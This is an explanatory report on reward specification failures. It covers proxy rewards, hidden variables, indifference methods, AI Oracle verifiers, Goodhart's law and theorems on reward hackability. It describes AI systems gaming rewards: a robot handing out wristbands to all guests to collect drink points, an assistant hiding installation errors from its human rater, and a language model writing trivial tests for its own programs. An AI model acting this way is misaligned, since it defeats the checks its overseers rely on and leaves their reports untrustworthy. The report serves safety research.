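# Proxy rewards and hidden facts: how reward specifications fail in indifference and Oracle designs

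## Rewards, hidden facts and the proxies that stand for them

A reward function is a rule that scores what an artificial agent does. Engineers specify a task by writing down which outcomes earn points, and a training algorithm then searches for behaviour that earns many. But what the designer cares about, the *target*, is often a fact that no sensor measures, such as a person's age or the truth of a forecast. The designer therefore rewards a *proxy*, an observable marker that normally accompanies the target. An agent that can influence the marker may then earn the reward even when the target is absent.

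A robot serving drinks at an event, for example, should give alcohol only to adults, but it can't observe guests' ages, only their wristbands. It also hands out the wristbands, so it can create what it later treats as proof of age. Similarly, an *Oracle*, an AI restricted to answering questions, should answer correctly, but its reward depends on whatever records the answer as correct. If the Oracle has some influence over that recording system, it can score well with a false answer. Both are examples of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once somebody optimises it.

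The two cases come from two 2017 papers by Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke, both revised in June 2018. The paper with the wristband robot is about *indifference methods*, which change a reward to remove the agent's incentive to alter the probability of a chosen event. Armstrong had worked on the idea since at least 2010, when he wrote a technical report on it for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. His post *All the indifference designs* later collected the proposals he knew of.

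In the companion paper, *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong (2017) starts from the point that even a perfectly confined AI affects the world through its answers, and looks for ways to score those answers that give the AI no incentive to manipulate its readers. The paper's term for an automatic scorer is "automated validation system". It is now more commonly called a *verifier*, meaning the program, model or procedure that decides whether an output earns reward.

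Both papers work out what an ideal reward-maximiser would do under a given reward, mostly through definitions, proofs and toy examples. The Oracle paper's experiments use networks with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. Whether a large trained model does the same as the ideal reward-maximiser is a separate empirical question.

### Agents, policies and expected reward

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the standard setup, in which an *agent* chooses actions and the *environment* is everything that responds to them. The agent takes an action, the environment returns an observation, the agent updates its internal state, and the cycle repeats. A *policy* is the rule that turns the internal state into an action. A thermostat, for example, has a very simple policy of switching the heating on below 19 degrees. Some policies are random and assign a probability to each action.

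The reward function $R$ gives a number for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. Because environments involve chance, the same policy can produce different totals on different runs, so the comparison between policies goes by the average total, with each possible total weighted by its probability. This average is the *expected reward*. For a policy $\pi$ that starts in state $s_0$ and runs until step $T$, Murphy writes it as

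$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the weighted average. Suppose a delivery robot has a short route that earns 10 points nine times in ten and nothing otherwise, and a long route that always earns 8. The short route has an expected reward of 9, so the best policy takes it, even though one run in ten ends with nothing.

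Saying that an agent "maximises" reward means only that its policy scores highest under this formula, not that the agent desires reward. $R$ is the formula's only term for the designer's purpose, so two policies that earn the same reward rank equally, even if one achieves the target and the other satisfies only the proxy.

### States that the agent observes only in part

The simplest models, called Markov decision processes (MDPs), assume that each observation reveals the whole state of the environment, as a chessboard nearly does. In a *partially observable* MDP (POMDP), the agent receives only observations that depend on the state. For example, the state may include an attendee's age when the agent observes only a youthful face, which is weak evidence of age. Age is then a *hidden variable*, a fact about the world that the agent, its judge or both cannot observe directly.

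Once part of the state is out of sight, the latest observation is seldom enough to act on. A card player who remembers which cards have gone does better than one who looks only at the table. For this reason the more general setting in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) lets a policy depend on everything the agent has observed so far. A *history* is the full sequence of observations and actions in one episode,

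$$h_n = o_0\,a_0\,o_1\,a_1 \dots o_n$$

and the wristband robot's histories are very short: how the attendee looks, whether the robot gives a wristband, what it observes next, whether it gives a drink, and what follows.

The LessWrong post *Indifference: multiple changes, multiple agents* defines a reward function as any map from histories to real numbers. The ordinary step-by-step reward of an MDP is the special case that depends only on the last two elements of the history. The wider definition is useful for tasks like leaving each room as tidy as it was at the start, where the score depends on both the first and last observations. A reward computed from the complete history can also take late evidence into account, such as a check of the attendee's papers after the drink has been served.

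Nothing is lost by waiting, at least when episodes are finite, because the step-by-step rewards along a history simply add up to one number for the whole of it. If $\mu(h \mid \pi)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ leads to the complete history $h$, the expected reward is

$$V(R, \pi) = \sum_{h} \mu(h \mid \pi)\, R(h)$$

But a complete history contains only what the agent observed and did. If nobody checks the customer's age, the history doesn't include it, and two evenings with identical histories must earn the same reward even if the customer was 15 on one and 50 on the other. A reward defined on histories therefore can't depend directly on the hidden fact, but at most on how probable the history makes it.

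### Indicator variables and the unseen coin

In ordinary probability theory an indicator variable is a switch, with the value 1 if an event happened and 0 if it did not. Armstrong uses it in that plain sense in the Oracle paper. The indifference paper needs a wider notion, because a history may end with the matter still open. There the indicator variable of an event $X$ is a number from 0 to 1, namely the probability, given the complete history, that $X$ happened:

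$$I_X(h_n) = P(X \mid h_n)$$

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin under a cup at the start of an episode, and the agent may lift the cup or leave it alone. Let $X$ be the event that the coin landed heads. If the agent lifts the cup, the history includes the face of the coin and $I_X$ is 1 or 0. If it leaves the cup alone, the history ends with no evidence either way and $I_X$ is 1/2. The coin has still landed heads or tails, but $I_X$ depends only on the evidence in the history.

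If the agent's reward is $I_X$, it gets 1/2 for certain by leaving the cup alone. If it lifts the cup, it gets 1 or 0 with equal probability, which also averages 1/2. The agent therefore gains nothing by looking or by refusing to look. But if it can turn the coin over, and $X$ now means that the coin ends the episode heads up, it can raise its average reward to 1 by turning every tail into a head.

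Indicator variables also let a designer switch between two rewards, $R_1$ for when $X$ happened and $R_0$ for when it did not:

$$I_X R_1 + (1 - I_X) R_0$$

With the cup lifted, the agent's score comes from one of the two. With the coin unseen, it is the average of both.

Somebody has to supply the probabilities for this to work, and the value 1/2 is right only if the coin is fair. If the coin lands heads seven times in ten but the designer models it as fair, leaving the cup alone still earns a reward of 0.5, while lifting it earns 0.7 on average. An agent that learns from experience will end up lifting the cup every time. A small error about a hidden fact has created an unintended incentive. The probabilities are easy to check for a coin, but much harder to check for a stranger's age or the truth of an unverified answer.

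### Hidden from the agent, from the judge, or from both

Much depends on who cannot see the target. By the *judge* is meant whatever determines the reward: a person, a program or a formula.

Suppose first that the reward is hidden only from the agent. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) points out that standard theory allows for hidden states but assumes that the agent always observes its reward. A monitored MDP drops that assumption and adds a separate process, the monitor, which controls when the agent sees the reward. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), an agent in a row of cells can push a button to turn on monitoring, which lets it observe its rewards but incurs a penalty. The best policy is to walk to the rightmost cell with monitoring off, because the agent receives the reward there whether or not it observes it. But the agent has to push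 the button at some point to learn that the cell gives a reward.

The term "proxy reward" can be confusing here. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) uses it for the signal that the agent observes, but the agent's score still includes the true reward, observed or not. The signal gives the agent information and does not replace the true reward as the target. The agent may perform badly out of ignorance, and the paper calls the problem "hopeless" if the reward is never observable. But the agent has no incentive to fake the signal, since doing so would not raise its score.

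A reward based on a person's ratings can encourage an agent to hide its failures when that person cannot see everything that happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI assistant that installs software for a user and can send error messages to a place where the user will not find them. The assistant has full access to the state of the machine, but the user, who rates the work, sees only the visible output and may well prefer a failed installation without an error message to one with it. Giving the assistant better information does not help and could make the problem worse, because an agent that can tell which failures leave a trace can also learn which ones to cover up.

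In the wristband example, the robot judges by appearances and the reward depends on the wristband, while the attendee's age stays unknown unless someone checks a document. The Oracle case is a little more complicated because the available information changes over time. In Armstrong's notation, the Oracle outputs an estimate $o$ of a quantity $F$, perhaps a company's profit next year, which nobody knows yet. Later, an internal system follows $F$ through some defined source, records a value $f$, and gives the reward $S(f, o)$, which scores how well the estimate fits the record. The target is $F$, but the score uses the proxy $f$, which is only as good as its source.

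A reward design can work even when the judge cannot see the target. If an honest doorman checks IDs and issues every wristband himself, a wristband is decent evidence of age, and rewarding a robot for serving people who wear one works fairly well. The design fails when the judge relies on the proxy and the agent helps produce it.

### Rewards that people write and rewards that systems learn

So far the reward has been a formula that somebody wrote down. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives chess as a case where this works, with a reward of 1 for a winning position, −1 for a losing one and 0 for every other. Protecting the queen needs no separate reward because it matters only if it helps to win. In less tidy domains there may be infinitely many states to score, and writing an accurate reward becomes difficult and perhaps impossible.

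The usual alternative is to learn the reward from people. In the common version, a person compares two stretches of behaviour, $h$ and $h'$, and picks the better one. The learning method assumes that the probability of choosing $h$ is

$$p(h, h') = \sigma\big(G(h) - G(h')\big)$$

where $G$ is the total reward along the stretch and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal totals give 1/2, and a large difference gives a probability close to 1 or 0. The system then fits the reward function that makes the recorded choices most likely. This is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to train chatbots.

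Lang and colleagues cite a proof that the method recovers the target under two conditions: people choose according to this kind of formula, and they observe everything. Unlimited comparisons then determine the total reward of every possible sequence of states up to an added constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best. Real comparisons break both conditions.

When people choose between clips of behaviour, they consider both the reward so far and what they expect to happen next. Van Roy recalls an experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player must climb a ladder to reach a key. The policy trained on human choices stalled at the top of the ladder. People had preferred clips that showed progress towards the key, so the learned reward function rewarded the progress itself.

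His lecture notes include a three-state model that shows how bad this can get. An agent waits in a common state worth 0, passes through an intermediate state worth −1, and reaches a goal worth a large reward $M$ before it returns to the waiting state. The proxy agrees with the true reward everywhere except in the intermediate state, where it gives $M/20$. If, for illustration, $M$ is 20 and the average wait is 100 steps, a full circuit takes 102 steps and earns 21 points by the proxy, about 0.2 a step. Staying in the intermediate state earns 1 a step. The best policy by the proxy is therefore to stay there forever, at a true reward of −1 a step, which is the worst average any policy can get. The proxy is wrong about only one of the three states, and the error comes from mistaking a means for an end rather than from a hidden fact.

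The other condition fails when the rater can't see something relevant. Suppose a rater compares two recordings in which an attendee with a wristband receives a drink. The attendee is 30 in one and a tall 15-year-old in the other. If the recordings look alike, the rater has no reason to prefer either, and the fitted reward will score them the same. The rater cares about age and would say so if asked, but the data contain only wristbands. More comparisons of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of how much a wristband is worth.

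## The robot that gives everyone a wristband

Armstrong and O'Rourke's robot deals with one attendee at a time. Half the attendees are adults and half are minors. The robot sees only whether someone looks adult, and appearance matches actual age two-thirds of the time. Since the two groups are the same size, someone who looks adult is an adult with probability 2/3, and someone who looks young is an adult with probability 1/3.

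The episode has two decisions:

1. The robot gives the attendee a wristband, refuses one, or asks for ID. Asking for ID always leads to the right assignment.
2. If the robot decided without ID and got it wrong, there is a 1% chance that a human notices. The human then corrects the mistake, by taking the band from a minor or giving one to an adult, and the robot gets a penalty.
3. The robot sees whether the attendee now has a band, and serves or refuses a drink.

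The human takes the middle step, the only one in which anyone other than the robot investigates the attendee's age.

### One reward for the bands, another for the drinks

The first reward, $R_a$, is for assigning wristbands. It takes off one point for each penalty and one for each ID request:

$$R_a = -I_p - I_i$$

Here $I_p$ and $I_i$ are the indicator variables for a penalty and an ID request. The second reward is for serving drinks. Let $X_w$ be the event that the attendee has a wristband when the robot decides about the drink. Then

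$$R_d(X_w) = I_d\,(2I_w - 1)$$

where $I_d$ marks a served drink and $I_w$ marks a band. A drink for someone with a band earns +1, a drink for someone without one earns −1, and no drink earns nothing. The attendee's age appears in neither formula.

Proposition 6 in the indifference paper describes what a robot does when it maximises each reward separately, and then when it maximises their sum. Under $R_a$ alone, if the attendee looks adult, giving a band is a mistake with probability 1/3, and the human catches one mistake in a hundred, so the expected loss is 1/300. Refusing is a mistake with probability 2/3, so its expected loss is 2/300. Asking for ID always loses a full point. The robot therefore gives the band. If the attendee looks young, the expected losses for giving and refusing are swapped, so the robot refuses. It never asks for ID, because a certain loss of 1 is far worse than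 a small chance of the same loss.

With $R_d(X_w)$, the robot serves a drink to everyone with a band and to nobody else, which is what the designer wanted from the second decision. Each reward works for the decision it was written for. But if $R_d(X_w)$ also influenced the first decision, it would favour giving everyone a band, since an attendee without one can never earn the robot a point.

### Why the sum favours a band for everyone

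A robot that maximises $R_a + R_d(X_w)$ will serve whoever has a band, because any penalty is in the past by the time it decides about the drink. At the first decision, a band is therefore worth a future point.

Suppose the attendee looks young and the robot gives a band anyway. The attendee is a minor with probability 2/3, so the human steps in with probability 2/300. In that case the robot loses a point and the attendee loses the band. Otherwise, with probability 298/300, the robot serves a drink and gains a point. The expected total is 296/300, or about 0.987.

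If the robot refuses instead, the total is 0. There is a 1/300 chance that the attendee is an adult and the human hands over a band, but then the 1-point penalty cancels the point earned from the drink. Asking for ID loses 1 point and leads to a drink one time in three, so the total is −1 + 1/3 = −2/3. The same calculations for someone who looks adult give the remaining entries in the table.

| Attendee | Give a band | Refuse | Ask for ID |
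|---|---|---|---|
| Looks adult | 0.993 | 0 | −0.333 |
| Looks young | 0.987 | 0 | −0.667 |

Giving a wristband is best in both rows, so the robot gives one to everybody. It gets an average of 0.99 (the mean of 0.993 and 0.987), which is the 99/100 in the paper's proof. A robot that gives wristbands only to people who look adult gets 0.993 from half the attendees and 0 from the rest, an average of 149/300, or about 0.497.

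An attendee's looks still affect $R_a$, but only slightly. Compared with refusing, giving a wristband to someone who looks young raises the expected penalty by 1/300 and the reward from drinks by 0.99.

### What happens to the minors

The designer wanted adults to get drinks and minors not to. A simple way to score that is +1 for each adult served and −1 for each minor served. The comparison below uses the paper's probabilities but is not from the paper. In each policy, the robot serves whoever has a wristband at the end.

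If the robot gives everyone a band, every adult gets a drink, and so does every minor except the 1% whose bands the human takes away. Per attendee, that is 0.5 adults and 0.495 minors served, for a score of 0.005. If the robot decides by looks who gets a band, 0.335 adults and 0.165 minors get drinks, for a score of 0.17. If it checks every ID, all the adults and no minors get drinks, for a score of 0.5.

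| Policy | Specified reward, $R_a + R_d(X_w)$ | Adults served minus minors served | The same, with the costs in $R_a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band everyone | 0.99 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Band by looks | 0.497 | 0.17 | 0.167 |
| Check every ID | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The first two columns of numbers rank the policies in opposite orders. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and here all three pairs are reversed. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this standard is strict, because a single reversed pair makes two rewards hackable.

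The specified reward subtracts a point for each ID request, presumably because checking IDs holds up the queue and annoys people, and the designer may well have intended this penalty. The last column therefore also subtracts the penalties in $R_a$ from the intended score. Checking every ID now comes last, as it does under the specified reward, and banding by looks comes first. Checking IDs would be worthwhile only if the penalty per request were less than a third of a point.

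The robot's failure in this model is that it prefers giving everyone a wristband to giving wristbands based on looks. This reversal remains however one treats the burden of the ID checks, and avoiding those checks is not itself a failure.

### A band that carries no information

When an ID check decides who gets a wristband, everyone with a band is an adult. If the robot goes by looks, 67% of those with a band are adults, compared with 50% of all attendees. If the robot gives everyone a band, the figure is 50.25%, and the extra 0.25 percentage points come entirely from the human's rare corrections.

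In all three cases, the drink reward is one point for a drink served to someone with a band, whether the band followed a passport check or the robot gave it out without one. The probability that the attendee has a band is 0.005 if the robot refuses everyone and 0.995 if it refuses nobody. In the paper's terms, $X_w$ is *riggable* because its probability depends on the robot's policy. The probability that the attendee is an adult stays at one half whatever the robot does.

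The robot can estimate an attendee's age as well as the evidence allows and still give a wristband to someone who is probably 15, because its estimate has almost no effect on its score. Even if it knew for certain that the attendee was a minor, giving the wristband would earn it 0.98 points on average (a 99% chance of gaining a point and a 1% chance of losing one), while refusing would earn it 0.

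Something very similar has happened with a trained language model. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) gave a Gemini 1.5 Flash model programming problems to solve in two steps. First the model wrote test cases, which a second language model scored for validity and correctness. Then it wrote a program, which was scored on how many of the model's own tests it passed. The reward did not measure how much of the problem the tests covered.

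Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but too simple, such as tests that all had the same right answer. A program could pass them without solving the problem. The measured reward rose over training, but the programs did badly on good tests that the researchers had held back.

The tests correspond to the wristbands. Passing a varied set of tests is decent evidence that a program works, but passing ten tests that all have the same answer is not, and here the model wrote the tests itself. The researchers call this *multi-step reward hacking*, in which the high reward requires a combination of at least two steps. The robot's policy fits the definition because a band without a drink earns nothing and a drink without a band loses a point.

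They then trained the model with the same scores, but rewarded each step only for its own score, not for later ones. The measured reward was lower, but the programs did better on the held-back tests. With this method, only $R_a$ would determine how the robot assigns bands, so it would go back to banding by looks. The method doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that lists the expected answers.

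The experiment is evidence that ordinary training can find the two-step strategy, but not that it usually does. The researchers designed the task to make the strategy available, and they told the model it was a "bad programmer" so that training would have something to improve.

### Would a larger penalty or more checks be enough?

The obvious objection is that the penalty is far too small, and perhaps the designer only needs to change the numbers. A robot will hand out bands freely if it almost always gains a point, and loses one only in the rare case that someone catches it.

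Let the penalty be $P$ points instead of 1, let the human catch a share $q$ of wrong assignments instead of 1%, and leave the price of an ID request at 1. The attendees who look young are the ones to watch, since the robot should band the others anyway. For someone who looks young, the three choices are now worth:

- $1 - \tfrac{2}{3}q(1+P)$ for giving a band
- $\tfrac{1}{3}q(1-P)$ for refusing
- $-\tfrac{2}{3}$ for asking for ID

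Giving a band beats refusing when the penalty $P$ is below $3/q - 3$, and beats asking for ID when $P$ is below $5/(2q) - 1$. Giving everyone a band is no longer the best option once $P$ exceeds the lower threshold.

| Share of mistakes the human catches | Penalty above which banding everyone stops paying | What the robot then does with those who look young |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 249 | Asks for ID |
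| 10% | 24 | Asks for ID |
| 50% | 3 | Refuses a band |
| 75% | 1 | Refuses a band |

With the original 1% of checks, the penalty has to be about 250 times the value of a drink, partly because the robot is unsure of the attendee's age. If it knew that someone was a minor, a penalty of 99 would be enough to make refusing at least as good as giving a band. But someone who looks young is an adult one time in three, and refusing an adult also risks the penalty. The two risks largely cancel, so the penalty at which refusing matches giving a band triples to 297. Asking for ID avoids the risk altogether and becomes the better choice at a lower penalty, 249.

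With a penalty above 249, the robot asks everyone who looks young for ID, and above 399 it asks everybody. Fewer minors get a drink, which may be all the designer cares about. But if an ID request really takes a point off the score, checking those who look young scores −0.167 on the measure in the last column of the earlier table, worse than the 0 for giving everyone a wristband. With a 1% rate of checks, no penalty makes the robot hand out wristbands based on looks. That policy can be the best one only if the human catches at least a quarter of the mistakes.

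Economists know this trade-off from the study of crime. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1974) assumes that people commit an offence when its expected utility is higher than what they could get by spending their time and resources on something else. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as other people but different costs and benefits. Likewise, the robot maximises the same kind of sum whether it bands everyone or checks every ID.

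Since checking takes more resources than threatening a penalty, Becker's analysis seems to favour severe penalties that are rarely imposed. Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2011), in *An extension of the Becker proposition to non-expected utility theory*, point out that the argument also covers an employer whose agent can misuse the employer's facilities, which is close to the robot's position. They discuss a penalty of the form $c/p$, where $p$ is the chance of being caught and $c$ is a constant, so halving the chance doubles the penalty. The robot's threshold has nearly this form when checks are rare.

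Dhami and al-Nowaihi list objections to severe penalties, including the harm done when a huge fine falls on an innocent person. The robot's honest mistakes raise a similar problem. A robot that goes by looks gets one attendee in three wrong through no fault in its policy, and the human penalizes those mistakes the same way as the mistakes of a robot that bands everyone. With a penalty of 249 points, honest mistakes lose the robot 0.83 points per attendee, more than it can earn from the drinks, so it turns to checking IDs.

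More frequent checks don't have this drawback, and they deter the robot more than their effect on the expected penalty suggests. With a penalty of 1, the human has to catch three mistakes in four, so the expected penalty for a wrong band is 0.75 points. With checks at 1%, the expected penalty has to reach 2.49. Becker mentions a common view among people with judicial experience that the chance of conviction deters more than the size of the punishment. That holds in this model largely because a correction also takes away the band, and with it the drink reward. But a human who catches three-quarters of the mistakes has to do most of the robot's job.

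One adjustment to the numbers does produce the right behaviour even with a 1% check rate. If the designer multiplies both the penalty and the points deducted for an ID request by the same factor above 297, the robot gives out wristbands based on looks. Shrinking the drink reward to less than 1/297 of a point has the same effect, and the robot will still serve drinks correctly because any positive reward is enough for that.

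How large the factor must be depends on facts about the event that have nothing to do with anyone's age. If the human turns out to catch one mistake in 200 instead of one in 100, the factor has to be above 597. If each attendee with a band comes back for three drinks and the robot earns a point for each, it has to be above 891. In either case, a robot with the factor set at 300 would go back to giving everyone a wristband. The repairs that Armstrong and O'Rourke propose instead change the event that the drink reward depends on, or compensate the robot when one reward gives way to the other, so that the robot no longer gains anything from an extra wristband.

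## Goodhart's law and the ways a proxy separates from its target

The British economist Charles Goodhart stated his law in 1975, at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney. Central banks had been using past statistical relationships to set targets for the money supply, and those relationships were breaking down. In a later account, which a blog reprinted as *goodharts law* (2018), he recalls that the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 could explain some of the breakdown, but that it seemed worst for exactly the quantities the banks had chosen as targets. He told the conference, in what he meant as a humorous throwaway line, that an "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by someone who wants to use it for control.

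The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), an anthropologist's comment on the growth of auditing in British universities. Strathern's example is the upper second-class degree, which distinguishes less and less between students as everybody comes to expect one.

Goodhart's sentence describes a relationship between two quantities, one of which a policy-maker hopes to control through the other. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the relationship is genuine rather than a statistical fluke, but that it depends on the institutions in place when the data were collected. Strathern's sentence mentions only the measure, and uses "target" to mean the measure people aim at. This report uses "target" to mean the thing the measure stands for. Wristbands fit Goodhart's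 version better, because how well they indicate age depends on how the venue hands them out.

### Four mechanisms at a concert venue

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms that Garrabrant had listed earlier. The wristband robot in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) is a convenient example to test them on. It works at a large concert venue where adults and teenagers all want to drink.

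Regressional Goodhart affects any inexact proxy. If the proxy equals the target plus random noise, choosing cases with a high proxy value selects for high noise as well as a high target value. At the venue, choosing people who look adult raises the share of adults from one half to two-thirds, but the remaining third are minors. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable. It is usually mild, since choosing by looks still yields a larger share of adults than choosing at random.

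The strength of the effect depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, find only a very weak effect when the errors are normally distributed. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the target's, so that extreme errors are more common than extremely good cases, the proxy and the target correlate negatively among the highest proxy values. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formalises the law without an independence assumption.

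Extremal Goodhart occurs when selecting on a proxy leads to unusual cases where its old relationship to the target no longer holds. For example, a promoter who books whichever events attract the most adult-looking guests might end up with a run of costume nights, where a suit and a moustache are weak evidence of age. A rule fitted to ordinary crowds, half of them adults, can also fail badly at a concert where nine guests in ten are minors. Even if looks match age as often as before, only 2 in 11 of the adult-looking guests are adults. Strictly speaking, this is extremal Goodhart only if the selection itself led to that crowd.

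Causal Goodhart begins with an intervention. In the subtype that Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, someone sets the measure directly, as a teacher might by changing pupils' grades without changing what they know. Similarly, if a doorman checks IDs and gives wristbands only to adults, you can find adults by looking for wristbands, but giving a child a wristband doesn't make the child older. This failure can happen even if there is no noise and everyone understands how wristbands and age were related.

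Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own goals. Teenagers who learn that the staff judge age by looks will dress to look older. Suppose this raises the share of minors who look adult from one third to two thirds, the same share as among the adults. Looks then carry no information about age, and half of those who look adult are minors.

### Why the robot's failure is causal

The robot's case seems closer to causal Goodhart than to the teenagers' case, even though the designer offers points and the robot finds an unwelcome way to collect them. Manheim and Garrabrant call such cases "cobra effects", after a supposed episode in colonial India in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. They list cobra effects under the adversarial heading, but describe the normal kind as causal Goodhart by metric manipulation. The incentive explains why the breeders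 act, but the damage comes from what they do to the measure. Similarly, the robot does its damage by handing out bands, and it has no goal beyond the reward that the designer gave it.

Usage of "adversarial" varies. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) apply the term whenever a policy actively manipulates its proxy, which would include the robot. They considered the language models they studied too weak to do this, and warned that their results might not carry over to stronger ones. By 2025, a model in the experiment by Farquhar and colleagues was manipulating its proxy by writing easy tests for its own programs.

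Measuring the old correlation more accurately would not fix the robot's reward. Suppose the designer studies last season's concerts, when a doorman checked every ID, and finds that everybody with a band was an adult. More data would make this finding more certain, but the robot would still earn a point for each drink served to someone with a band, whether or not that person is an adult.

Or suppose the doorman judged age by appearance, so that two-thirds of those with bands were adults. The designer could lower the drink reward to a third of a point to reflect this (2/3 minus 1/3). For an attendee who looks young, giving a band would then be worth about 0.32 points and refusing slightly less than 0, so the robot would still give everyone a band. The estimate was correct for the doorman's bands but doesn't apply to the robot's, and the designer couldn't learn this from last season's data,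 however much of it there was.

### How rarely two different rewards are safe to exchange

The four mechanisms describe how a proxy fails, and Skalse and colleagues ask when it can be guaranteed not to. They call two rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ *unhackable* over a set of policies if the rewards never rank two policies in the set in opposite orders. Switching to a policy that scores higher on one reward then never lowers the score on the other. Over the set of all policies, including stochastic ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or if one of them gives every policy the same value and is therefore useless as a guide.

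Skalse and colleagues' example of a household robot shows how much random choices matter. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 point each, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this pair of rewards is unhackable, because a policy with a higher proxy score cleans at least one more counted room, which is worth at least as much as the kitchen. The pair becomes hackable if the robot can choose at random. A policy that cleans the attic half of the time and never cleans the other rooms scores 0.5 on both rewards. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40% of the time scores 0.4 on the proxy and 1.4 on the true reward, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders.

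The general proof relies on a policy's expected reward being a weighted sum. Each state and action contributes its reward times the expected number of visits, with later visits counting for less if the designer discounts the future. The argument is simplest for policies with memory, which can use a weighted coin toss at the start to choose between following a policy that is best by both rewards and one that is worst by both. For any other policy, some weighting of the coin matches its value by $R_1$, and some weighting matches its value by $R_2$. If the two weightings differ, a coin halfway between them gives a mixture that scores higher than the policy by one reward and lower by the other. This cannot happen in an unhackable pair, so the weightings must always agree, and both rewards rank all policies alike.

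The theorem has three main premises:

- The environment has finitely many states and actions.
- The reward depends only on the current state and action.
- The set of policies contains an *open set*, which means, roughly, some policy together with every small variation of its probabilities.

The last premise is hard to avoid, because keeping only policies that are nearly optimal by the proxy, or nearly deterministic, still allows small variations.

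The impossibility result does not hold for a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that in this case there is always a useful, unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition to this theorem, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, any reward that distinguishes them either ranks them as the true reward does or reverses that ranking. The paper also extends the theory to agents that plan with a faulty model of their environment, where it finds a similar impossibility result but no counterpart to the exception for finite lists.

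The theorem assumes an agent that sees the whole state. The wristband robot can't treat adults and minors differently if they look the same, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it. This hardly matters, because the two rewards already rank banding everyone and banding by looks in opposite orders.

A proxy can also be hackable without ever being hacked. Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability "arguably too strict", partly because it counts policies that no training run would find. For example, the definition counts a policy where a dishwashing robot solves climate change, which would score badly by the proxy and very well by human values, even though a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to learn that policy.

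They conclude that designers must limit either the set of possible policies or the optimisation. For the robot, the obvious limit is a rule that nobody gets a band without an ID check. The robot then refuses everybody, because an ID request loses more points than the drinks can earn back. If the designer also reduces the penalty for an ID request to below a third of a point, the robot checks everyone and only adults get drinks. This remedy works if the designer knows which option to remove and what the robot will do without it.

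### Why the true reward rises before it falls

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, study the other limit, how hard to optimise. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. The points fill a polytope, a flat-faced solid in many dimensions, and each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy. Because expected reward is a weighted sum of the coordinates, each reward corresponds to a direction. The angle between two directions measures how far apart the rewards are, and it is zero exactly when they rank all policies the same way. Training on the proxy resembles moving through the polytope, always in the available direction that increases proxy reward fastest.

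In a two-dimensional version, a walker in a fenced field earns a point of proxy reward for each metre east, while the true reward increases fastest in a direction 60 degrees north of east. In the open field, each metre east also gains half a point of true reward. Then the walker meets a fence that runs from north-west to south-east. To get further east, the walker has to follow the fence south-east, and each metre along it gains 0.71 points of proxy reward but loses 0.26 points of true reward.

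Whether the true reward falls depends on both the fence and the angle between the proxy and the true reward. If the true reward pointed only 30 degrees north of east, the same slide along the fence would still gain 0.26 points per metre. In higher dimensions the walk meets one face of the polytope after another, and each change of direction may lower the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy gain per unit of distance can only shrink along the steepest route, which makes a fall in the true reward more likely as optimisation continues.

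They tested this in small artificial environments, including grids, cliffs and randomly generated worlds with up to 512 states. For each environment, they drew two random rewards and blended them into a series of proxies at different distances from the true reward. Across 30,400 data points, the true reward fell after an initial rise in 19.3% of runs. That share depends on how they drew the environments and rewards, so it doesn't estimate how often such falls occur in tasks that people set. They also found that the falls were less severe in agents trained to give less weight to later rewards, which fits the result of Farquhar and colleagues.

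### When to stop, and whether stopping helps the robot

The geometry suggests a rule for ending the training early. Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the proxy $R_1$ and the true reward is at most $\theta$. Let $\eta_i$ be the point for the policy $\pi_i$ after $i$ steps of training. The rule is to stop at the first step where

$$\frac{V(R_1, \pi_{i+1}) - V(R_1, \pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_1 \rVert$$

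where $\lVert R_1 \rVert$ is the length of the proxy's direction within the polytope. The left side is the proxy gain per unit of distance. Below the threshold, some reward within the permitted angle would get worse if training continued. In the field, the gain along the fence is 0.71 and the sine of 60 degrees is 0.87, so the walker stops at the fence. With an angle of 30 degrees the threshold is only 0.5, and the walker carries on.

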